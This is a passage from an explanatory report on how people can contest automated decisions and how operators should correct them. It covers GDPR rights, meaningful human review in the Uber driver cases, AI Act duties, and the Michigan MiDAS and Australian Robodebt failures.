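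Queries can also threaten other people's privacy, because a model's answers sometimes reveal information about the people in its training data. Huang and Grote note that the usual protections work only if the number of queries is limited. They accept that any limit makes people more likely to run out of queries before finding the error, and would set the limit according to what is at stake. Applicants could get around a limit by pooling their answers, especially if the model is simple.

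A third worry is that people will game the model. Huang and Grote point out that people who are already privileged find it easier to adjust their affairs to suit a model, so access could increase inequality. Gaming is a bigger problem for future applications than for challenges to past decisions. A person who contests a decision has to prove what was true when it was made, and knowing that they would have succeeded with less debt does not help them prove that they had less.

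Case workers, additional models and individual replies would all cost money. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that it may be questionable whether an organisation should automate a decision if it cannot give people the means to contest it. Huang and Grote are more cautious and leave open how much cost is tolerable. Checking the record with the applicant is much cheaper than either proposal, and would have been enough in the loan case.

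### What lawyers made of the explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked GDPR experts to judge technical explanations of a refused loan. They contacted about thirty people, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews. The experts took the role of a bank's in-house legal adviser. All of them saw a SHAP chart of which factors influenced the model's decisions overall. Each also saw two of three explanations of the individual decision: a SHAP chart for that customer, a table of counterfactuals from a program called DiCE, and a pair of rules from a program called LORE, one for the refusal and one that would have led to approval.

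| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Could a customer use it to contest the decision? | Could a customer use it to check that the decision was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | No | No |
| SHAP, one customer | 8 | Evenly divided | No |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | As many undecided as against | Divided |

The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete, and several suggested plain text instead of charts. One thought the DiCE table "seems great to make a customer happy" but could not see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. Another pointed out that the table let customers check whether the bank had entered their data correctly, which the invented applicant needs to do.

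Each expert judged two refusals, one of a customer who was a high risk and one of a customer the model had wrongly classed as high-risk. Their answers hardly differed between the two. One expert said they needed to know how the model worked, whatever the outcome, which makes sense for a lawyer checking compliance. The similar answers also fit the argument of Freiesleben and colleagues, because these methods describe a model's behaviour in the same way whether its decision is right or wrong. However, the study had too few participants to show how lawyers in general would judge such explanations.

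Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, offers a reason for the lawyers' difficulty. Lawyers work with facts, evidence and chains of argument, but one line of research gave them text in which the AI had marked the fragments most relevant to its classification. Tax lawyers also found technical explanations completely unlike what they were used to. Górski argues for "justifiable" AI instead, using credit scoring as the example. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, reach a similar view from psychology. People see even simple systems as expressing the intentions and values of the institution that uses them, so describing how a system produced an outcome does not answer all their questions.

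SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports Górski's argument that technical explanations amount to a "regulatory fiction". It also describes a 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber, which found that most research meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so. In a more recent attempt to connect them, *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), a legal expert sorts the AI Act's provisions into requirements, and the paper ranks explanation methods by their potential to meet them. This ranking could help an operator choose a method, but a method could meet every requirement and still give a refused applicant no basis for a challenge.

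An explanation that states the recorded inputs can expose a false entry, so calling it "regulatory fiction" seems too strong. The term is fairer for a chart that nobody at the bank can use to say why the decision was made.

### Fewer appeals, but whose?

An explanation can also discourage people from challenging a decision. The ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

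On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with an explanation of the process and 4.33 with an explanation of the outcome. Both averages were above the middle of the scale, so participants still leaned towards appealing.

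The more worrying result is that the explanation of the process lowered participants' intention to appeal by 0.80 points, compared with 0.93 for the explanation of the outcome, even though it gave them no information about whether the court had judged their own case correctly. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from something other than information about the case. The researchers found that a feeling of being respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. These findings support the concern of Wasserman Rozen and colleagues that explanations strengthen an institution's authority even when they do little to help people challenge its decisions.

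An explanation that makes people less inclined to appeal is desirable when the ruling is correct and the explanation helps them see why, because an appeal would waste their time and money. It is harmful when the ruling is wrong. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and half of the people in each group appeal. If explanations reduce that share to 40% in both groups, 90 people avoid a pointless appeal, but 10 others accept a ruling they could have overturned. A useful explanation would reduce appeals among the 900 people with correct rulings and increase them among the 100 with wrong ones. A court could not tell whether this was happening from the total number of appeals alone.

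*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (2025) distinguishes two reasons to let people contest a ruling, which are that it helps correct errors and that it respects their dignity. The experiment brings these two values into conflict, since an explanation that makes people feel respected may serve their dignity while leaving more errors uncorrected.

Nobody knows yet how large this problem is in real courts. The participants were imagining a ruling, with no money or freedom at stake. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on the UK, found no study of how AI-assisted processes affected the people whose cases went through them. A more informative experiment would plant a discoverable mistake in half of the rulings and measure whether an explanation made the participants who received those rulings more likely to appeal than the others.

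## What must an operator do when a decision is challenged?

Suppose the refused applicant writes to the lender that the missed payment on file belongs to somebody else. To handle the complaint properly, the lender has to apply two articles of the GDPR and take some steps that the GDPR leaves to its judgement. Article 22(3) lets people contest a fully automated decision, give their view of it and have a person intervene. Article 16 lets them get inaccurate data corrected, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

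### From complaint to correction

For this applicant, a sound procedure would have eight steps:

1. The lender accepts the complaint in whatever form it arrives and notes the date. Under the GDPR it normally has a month to respond, and can take two more if the case is complex.
2. It pauses whatever harm it can, in this case by keeping the application open.
3. It retrieves the record of the decision, including the inputs, the version of the formula and the cutoff of 350.
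4. It traces the missed payment to its source and finds out whose it was.
5. It asks for the applicant's side, and whether anything else in the file is wrong or missing.
6. A person with the power to change the result decides afresh. Without the missed payment the score is 300 + 120 − 60 = 360, so the lender grants the loan.
7. It tells the applicant what was wrong, what it has changed and why the new decision came out as it did.
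8. It sends the correction to everyone who received the false record from it.

The lender has to check the inputs before it runs the formula again, because the same record would produce another 320. It should also do most of the checking itself. An applicant can hardly prove that they never had an account with a company, but whoever reported the missed payment should be able to show whose account it was.

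Pausing matters more when a decision takes away something a person already has, such as a benefit or a job. Under Article 18, someone who disputes the accuracy of their data can have the organisation stop using it while it checks. This would keep the lender from using the missed payment in another decision, but it does not suspend a decision already made. Sometimes a partial pause is possible. A ride-hailing company that suspects a driver of inflating a fare could hold back the disputed money and let the driver keep working, though it could not reasonably let a driver keep working after a report of an assault.

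The lender also has to choose whether to apply its old rules or its current ones. If it raised its cutoff from 350 to 370 after the refusal, the corrected score of 360 would now be too low. Using the old cutoff is fairer, since the applicant would have had the loan months ago if the file had been right. The applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. On €10,000, a rate of 12% instead of 7% costs an extra €500 in a year, and repairing the harm would include repaying that money. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation only if somebody broke its rules, which may be hard to show if the lender had reasonably trusted a credit bureau.

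Article 19 requires an organisation to pass a correction on to everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. On request, it must also tell the person who those recipients are. The article does not require the organisation to tell the source of the data. If a phone company reported the missed payment to a bureau and the bureau sent it to five lenders, a correction by one lender would leave the error in place at the bureau and the other four lenders. The lender should therefore tell the bureau, which would then have to inform the other lenders. Otherwise, another lender may refuse the applicant a loan because of the same error.

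### Correcting a fact and disputing a prediction

The right to rectification covers inaccurate personal data, and European regulators apply it to scores and profiles as well as to the inputs. But a prediction is not inaccurate just because it does not come true. If a medical practice's software puts a patient in the group most likely to develop heart disease, that classification may be correct even if the patient never develops it. Article 16 would still let the patient add a statement, for instance with the results of a more thorough examination.

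The Court of Justice made a similar distinction in *Nowak* (2017), which concerned an Irish accountancy exam and was decided under the earlier data protection directive. A candidate cannot use the right to rectification to correct wrong answers after the exam, because the script accurately records what they knew at the time. The script would be inaccurate if someone had mixed up the papers and credited the candidate with another person's answers, and an examiner's comments would be inaccurate if they did not record what the examiner thought.

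The false missed payment is very like the mixed-up exam paper. By the same reasoning the 320 is inaccurate too, since it is not the score that the lender's own formula gives this applicant. Other complaints about the same refusal would fall on the other side of the line:

| What the applicant says | What is in dispute | What the lender should do |
|---|---|---|
| "That missed payment isn't mine." | A fact | Correct the record |
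| "So my score should not be 320." | A result calculated from a false fact | Replace it with 360 |
| "I paid late because my employer paid me late." | A true but incomplete record | Add the explanation and have a person weigh it |
| "Your formula underestimates people like me." | The prediction | Review the decision, though it probably need not change the score |

Someone with the last complaint has to rely on the right to contest the decision, which Article 22(3) provides only if the decision was fully automated. For consumer loans, the new credit directive also gives a right to a review when the decision was only partly automated.

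Operators can introduce inaccuracies by recording predictions as facts. Software might estimate an 80% chance that a driver committed fraud, and that prediction may be reasonable even if the driver is honest. But if the operator's records or letters then state that the driver committed fraud, they make a claim about what happened, and the driver should be able to have it corrected if it is false.

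### What makes a review meaningful?

Article 22(3) does not define human intervention. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the driver cases described below, says that European regulators require more than a symbolic act. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Regulators also expect the reviewer to assess all the relevant data, including anything the decision-subject has added.

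The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tried to make this test more practical. Its draft guidance, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on scientific literature, the experience of the authority's staff and the few available court decisions. The final version followed in July 2025. It requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, not only those the algorithm received, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

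That requirement rules out a common kind of review, in which an employee looks at the same screen as before and confirms that the system did produce 320. The reviewer needs the applicant's letter, the source of each entry and enough knowledge of the formula to see which entries mattered. Competence also requires time. Someone who has to clear 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is too little to call a credit bureau. Formal authority doesn't help much either if managers question every reversal and never question a confirmation.

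### Two employees in Kraków

The leading cases on symbolic review concern Uber. Four drivers lost their accounts after Uber accused them of fraud. *Uber judgment*, by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, reports that software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and then two members of Uber's risk team examined the case. The team's protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings. Uber sent three of the drivers messages with no details of the alleged fraud and told all four that its decision was final.

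WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first judgment, notes that two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The Amsterdam court accepted this as human involvement, but the Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the appeal judges found no proof that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act". They had seen no examples or figures showing that the team talked to drivers before deciding on permanent deactivation.

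Three drivers won on this point and the fourth lost. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver in person before the deactivation, and the judges thought this made real human intervention plausible. The interview was evidence that somebody had considered more than the software's output, although it does not prove that Uber judged the driver correctly, since an employee can listen to a driver without reconsidering the decision. Uber had no such evidence for the other three. An operator that wants to rely on its reviewers therefore has to record what they looked at, whom they spoke to and what they concluded.

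The court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold all information. Metikoš reports that Uber and Ola, a rival company in a linked case, had to disclose the factors behind their automated decisions and how much weight those factors generally carried. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the April ruling.

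### The €824,990,000 fine

A second group of drivers went to the regulators instead. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of drivers in France, who eventually numbered 171. The case passed to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for its conduct between 2018 and 2022.

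The Dutch authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions that the GDPR prohibits and had not told drivers enough about them, as summarised in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers they flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. The French authority CNIL's announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026), refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". In the 2023 case, by contrast, Uber could cite the involvement of two employees.

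Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR than Uber. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that Uber's fine is about 1.85% of its 2025 turnover, less than half of the legal maximum.

Uber has appealed the fine, which it calls disproportionate, and disputes some of the facts. No court has yet given a final decision. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also said that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). Uber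 now has human reviews, and drivers can appeal.

The figure of 126 is a weak defence, because it covers only one year and excludes everyone whom the software suspended temporarily. A driver who cannot work for a few days loses that income even if the suspension was a mistake. The dispute about permanent deactivation is more serious, because part of the decision against Uber may be overturned if the company can show that people really decided those cases. Uber would need better evidence than it offered the Court of Appeal in 2023, when it also said that employees had reviewed the files.

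The fine does not compensate any driver. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers get their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. The fine came six years after the first complaint. Phoning each driver before deactivation would have taken longer than using software alone, but far less than six years.

### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

A review that satisfies a court can still miss the error. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), Sele and Chugunova gave 292 people a prediction task and let them choose between recommendations from an algorithm and from another person. Some participants could adjust the recommendation they received, while others had to accept it. Those who could adjust it were less likely to do so when it was among the least accurate.

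Reversals can also be rare outside the laboratory. From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. This low rate does not by itself prove that the clerks were careless. Judging reviewers by their reversal rate requires an independent estimate of how often the system errs. If a system gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong and reviewers reverse six, they miss at least 94 errors, but if it gets only six wrong, the same six reversals could correct every error.

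The British regulator engaged with over 30 employers about automated recruitment. It reported in March 2026 that employers often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision*.

A more encouraging result comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A program showed them a risk score for each report, but for a time a fault made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's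 account and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit the case.

All of these people were checking outputs that nobody had yet challenged. A reviewer who handles a complaint has an advantage, because the decision-subject has said what seems wrong. Appeals in American health insurance suggest that this advantage can be large. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2018 that private Medicare insurers had reversed about 75% of their own refusals when patients or doctors appealed. The report did not separate automated refusals from others, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But patients and doctors appealed only about 1% of refusals, so even with a high reversal rate, appeals corrected few of the mistakes overall.

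Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, argues that relying on human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, while others stressed officials' discretion or required their involvement to be meaningful. Green found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. The policies also make it easier to justify a faulty system, because an agency can point to the human who is supposed to catch the system's errors. When something goes wrong, that person may be blamed instead of those who chose the system.

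Sele and Chugunova's experiment gives this argument some support. Participants chose the algorithm over an equally accurate person 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust its recommendations, although they used this option badly.

Green's criticism applies most strongly to an official who must approve every output. It is weaker against a review that starts from a complaint, where a person supplies a fact the system lacked. The hypothetical applicant needs such a review however good the formula is. But a lender could misuse the procedure by answering every criticism of its formula by saying that anyone may ask for a review. Most people never ask, and correcting one person's file doesn't fix a faulty formula for everyone else.

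Green would require agencies to show, before the public approves an algorithm's use, that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that the planned oversight works. An operator could test the oversight fairly cheaply by putting files with known errors among its reviewers' ordinary cases, then counting how many errors they correct and how many sound decisions they overturn.

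## What must an operator do when the system itself is at fault?

Suppose the lender traces the false missed payment to a change in the credit bureau's software. The bureau used to match payment records to people by customer number. Last year it switched to surname and date of birth, so it sometimes files one person's missed payment under another person's name. The lender searches its refusals since the switch and finds 1,200 other applicants whose missed payments were matched this way. With correct records, 300 of them would have scored at least 350, and none of those 300 had complained.

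Reviewing only the original complaint would have corrected one file. The lender found the other applicants because somebody asked how the error got into the file and which other files had gone through the same step. Unlike a typing mistake, which usually affects one person, a faulty matching rule, weight or cutoff can affect thousands.

### Refusals that nobody can check

Many faults never produce a complaint or any other evidence. A default shows up in the lender's accounts, but a refused applicant never gets the chance to show that they would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. If a lender approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants and 300 of those approved default, it knows that 5% of its approvals went wrong, but it cannot tell whether 100 or 2,000 of its 4,000 refusals were mistakes.

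Retraining can make this worse, because the new model learns only from people the old one approved. If the old model refused nearly all seasonal workers, the new one has almost no evidence that they repay.

The lender could find out by approving a few applicants at random from just below the cutoff. Suppose it lends to 200 people who scored between 340 and 349, and 188 of them (94%) repay. If the repayment rate just above the cutoff is also 94%, the lender has been turning away people who are as likely to repay as those it accepts. Some of the 200 will default, which hurts them as well as the lender, so the sample should stay small. An agency that accuses people of fraud can run a safer test by having staff investigate a random sample of its accusations from scratch.

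### Can anyone reconstruct the decision?

To work out which decisions a fault affected, the lender needs several records of each one:

| Record | In the loan case | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | Income of €3,000, one missed payment, debt at 30% | The lender, though only the bureau knows how it matched the payment |
| Model version and settings | The formula in use in May, with a 40-point penalty | The provider, if it runs the model on its own servers |
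| Threshold and other rules | Approve at 350 | The lender |
| Output | 320 | The lender, and sometimes the provider |
| Human action | Who saw the score, what else they considered and what they decided | The lender, if anybody wrote it down |

The organisation that must explain a decision may not have the evidence to do so. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot describes AI-assisted decisions as chains of models, data sources, software services and human interventions, often controlled by different organisations. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds. Without a change log, they may be unable to establish which configuration produced a disputed result.

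As with a bought credit score, the operator's contract should give it access to the records the provider holds. Deciding how long to keep records is harder, because data protection law discourages organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, but faults can take years to surface. American lenders must generally keep application records for 25 months after telling the applicant the result. Michigan's unemployment agency, discussed below, had to review decisions that were nearly four years old.

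### Watching for drift

A system can also become less accurate without anyone changing it, because the applicants or the economy have changed. Many lenders watch for this kind of drift with the population stability index, which compares the spread of scores now with the spread at release. The lender sorts scores into bands and calculates

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

where $e_i$ is the share of applicants in band $i$ at release and $a_i$ is the share now. For the invented lender, the figures might be:

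| Score | At release | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 300 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| 300–349 | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| 350–399 | 35% | 25% | 0.034 |
| 400 or more | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.098 |

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change, and a value above 0.25 means a major shift. The lender's value of 0.098 would count as little change. Yet the share of applicants it refuses has risen from 45% to 60%, or 1,500 more refusals per 10,000 applications. The lender should therefore also track its refusal rate.

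The index does not identify the cause of a change either. Poorer people may be applying, or the bureau may be adding other people's missed payments to their files. It also misses some faults altogether:

- A fault can be too small to register. If the bureau's error pushed 1% of applicants from the 350–399 band into the one below, the index would be about 0.0007, although 100 people in every 10,000 would wrongly lose their loans.
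- The scores can stay the same while their meaning changes. In a recession, people with the same income and debts may become less likely to repay, but the index would still be zero.
- A fault that was there at release is part of the baseline, so the index never shows it.

To catch these faults, the lender has to check samples of its data and compare its predictions with what happened. That comparison can take a year or more for loans, and for refused applicants there is usually no outcome to compare.

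### The AI Act's chain of duties

For high-risk systems, the AI Act divides the work of finding and fixing faults between the provider and the operator:

1. The provider must build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its life (Article 12). Provider and operator must each keep the logs under their control, normally for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26).
2. The operator must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use (Article 26).
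3. If the operator has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend its use.
4. It must also inform the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, which is the regulator that enforces the Act.
5. A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and tell operators where relevant (Article 20). If the system poses a risk of the kind in step 3, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.
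6. An operator that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately. The provider must report it to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner if someone has died or the harm is widespread (Article 73).
7. Throughout the system's life, the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance, including data from operators (Article 72).

Serious incidents include malfunctions that lead to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Discriminatory refusals would probably count, but it is less clear whether the wrongly matched payments would. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written in summer 2026, the European Commission had not yet published its final guidance on reporting these incidents, and several member states had not appointed supervisory authorities.

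Six months of logs would also be too little for a fault that takes years to surface. The larger gap is that these articles cover the system but not the decisions it has already influenced. A provider could repair a faulty lending model and satisfy Article 20 even if everyone the model had wrongly refused still had no loan.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

Regulation 2026/1744 does not change the wording of Articles 12, 19, 20, 26 and 73, but it postpones most of these duties to December 2027. Articles 72 and 73 are in the same chapter as the right to explanation, so it is similarly unclear whether they already apply.

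The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. If a provider puts a credit model on the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply only if the design later changes significantly. The regulation's preamble extends this exemption to new copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private lender could use an old design indefinitely. This gives companies a reason to avoid thorough repairs, which might count as significant changes and trigger those duties.

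Other amendments affect how providers and operators look for faults:

- The Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans. It must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.
- The AI Office, part of the Commission, will receive the serious-incident reports for some systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company. It must pass the information to the national authority.
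- Authorities can fine providers and their suppliers who fail to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give. An operator still has to negotiate its own access.
- Under strict conditions, operators may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias. They have no duty to do so.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

Two government systems show what happens when an operator is slow to act on a fault. Both largely followed rules that people had written, unlike modern machine-learning models.

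Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began developing a system called MiDAS with private contractors in 2011, and from October 2013 used it to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a Sixth Circuit ruling in one of the resulting lawsuits, describes software that followed logic trees. MiDAS recorded fraud if a claimant did not return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers.

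The agency also averaged people's wages over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged annual income, so someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and claimed benefits for the other eight appeared to have hidden $500 of wages in each week of unemployment. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. The averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in one batch of cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

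The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015 and then reviewed the old ones. The results come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and the total number of reversals from MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017):

| How the agency made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
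|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to staff | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% (43,928 cases) |

Another widely cited figure, 93%, comes from the first 22,427 cases the agency reviewed, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The agency said that most people in the reversed cases had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. The distinction mattered because a fraud finding brought heavy penalties. In July 2017 Michigan dropped criminal charges against 186 people (Michigan Public (2017)).

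The difference between 85% and 44% doesn't prove that staff halved the error rate, since MiDAS may have sent them a different kind of case. Even so, nearly half of the findings that staff handled were overturned on review.

Nobody had appealed any of the 62,784 findings. Another 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, had gone through appeals. An agency that corrected only the decisions people challenged would therefore have missed most of its errors. Poor explanations may be one reason so few people appealed. A state audit in 2016 found that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them (FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016)).

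The fund that held the agency's penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. That growth was a good reason to check some of the cases by hand, even though it could have meant that the state had become much better at catching fraud.

By February 2019, two years after the main review began, the state had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people and was asking the public to help it find about 500 more (State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019)). Democrats in the state legislature objected that the refunds did not cover costs such as late-payment charges and court fees.

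A class action won a further $20 million in compensation, but only for about 3,200 people. Bridge Michigan reported that a judge gave final approval in January 2024, after nearly nine years of litigation. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022), people could join only if the state had first taken their money on or after 9 March 2015. Someone whose wages the state took in 2014 because of the same fault could get a refund but no share of the settlement.

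### Robodebt's unlawful debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. People who received a letter had to explain why their average income differed from the income they had reported. If they did not, the government treated the difference as a debt, even if they had moved or no longer had their payslips. Michigan also held a failure to respond against people.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government took money from benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. The judgment also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

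There is no error rate comparable to Michigan's. The government had no legal basis for any debt that rested on averaging alone, but when officials recalculated the debts properly, they found that some people did owe money.

Officials could have discovered this fault without better monitoring. Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, but the proposal that went to the Cabinet left the warning out. A tribunal later rejected averaging repeatedly in individual appeals, but the government kept using it for everyone else. A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by early 2017, yet the scheme continued for nearly three more years.

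In 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected. A settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million. Documents that the royal commission made public then supported a stronger claim, that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, including A$35 million for the company that funded the litigation. If the government took money that a person did not owe, that person can choose either A$1,750 without proving any further loss or an individual assessment that could bring more. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

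Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026). The package of welfare measures that introduced it was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

A European version of Robodebt might fall outside the AI Act, whose preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. More elaborate systems like MiDAS are harder to classify, because the 2026 regulation lists "expert and knowledge-based systems" among the types of AI. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions does not depend on whether a system counts as AI.

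### People who never complained

An operator should correct a wrong decision because it is wrong, and a complaint is only one way of finding that out. Once the invented lender knows about the matching fault, it has the same reason to help the 300 applicants who did not complain as it had to help the one who did. Article 5 of the GDPR partly supports this. It requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct inaccurate data, whether or not anyone asks, but does not expressly require them to reopen decisions based on those data.

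A duty to find and compensate these people would start before anyone had complained. If a fault affects 2% of decisions, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected decision, since $1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 0.95$. In Michigan, where 85% of the automated findings were wrong, a random sample of five would almost certainly have included a wrong one, though staff would have had to investigate each case properly to notice.

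After finding a fault, the operator would have to stop acting on the affected decisions, which includes halting the collection of disputed debts, and search its records for everyone involved. Some cases would remain uncertain because the evidence is missing. Michigan handled such cases well by reversing any finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, so claimants did not lose because an employer failed to reply.

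The operator would then have to reach people and pay them. For the second Robodebt settlement, the government sent notices by post, email, text message or its online portal (Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*). People had to register by 6 March 2026 to receive any money, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), although the court later accepted registrations made by mid-May. Only about 34% registered. The judge thought this figure was ambiguous, partly because many of those affected probably struggle with any kind of bureaucracy.

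The 2021 settlement had not required registration, and the government already knew whose money it had taken, so it could have paid the fixed sum automatically. But giving A$1,750 to all 381,000 people would cost about A$667 million, and only A$475 million was available, so this would have required a bigger fund or smaller payments. Individual assessments require people to come forward, since the government's records do not show who became ill or lost a home. A sensible compromise would be to pay everyone a basic amount automatically and let those with greater losses apply for more.

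Deadlines for claims should run from the day the operator tells people about the fault. Otherwise an operator can reduce what it owes by staying silent, and people like the Michigan claimants from 2014 lose their claims before they know they have them. Since July 2026, European consumer organisations have been able to bring group actions over breaches of the AI Act. These actions could help people who were refused loans, but probably not people who claimed benefits or applied for jobs.

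A compensation scheme also needs a rule for unclaimed money. Under the Robodebt settlement, any money left in the compensation fund goes back to the government, the operator that caused the harm, so it saves money whenever someone eligible doesn't claim. The leftover money could instead go to claimants or pay for a longer search for the other people harmed.

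## What should users be told about what the system can reliably do?

A loan officer who knows where a score tends to go wrong can sometimes prevent harm instead of leaving it to be compensated later, for instance by checking that a missed payment on file is the applicant's before refusing a loan. Users need an accurate account of the system from its provider, and results showing how well it performs where they work. The table lists six things the provider's account should cover, using the example of an invented hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

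| Item | Meaning | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The task and the people the provider designed the system for | Warns ward nurses that an adult patient may be developing sepsis |
| Operating conditions | What must be true for the stated performance to hold | Staff record temperature and blood pressure every four hours |
| Accuracy | The share of all outputs that are correct | Right about 95% of patients |
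| Error types | How often the system is wrong in each direction | Misses 10% of sepsis cases and sounds for 5% of other patients |
| Subgroup performance | The same measures for particular groups | Misses 28% of cases among cancer patients |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | Of 100 patients with a stated risk of 20%, about 20 develop sepsis |

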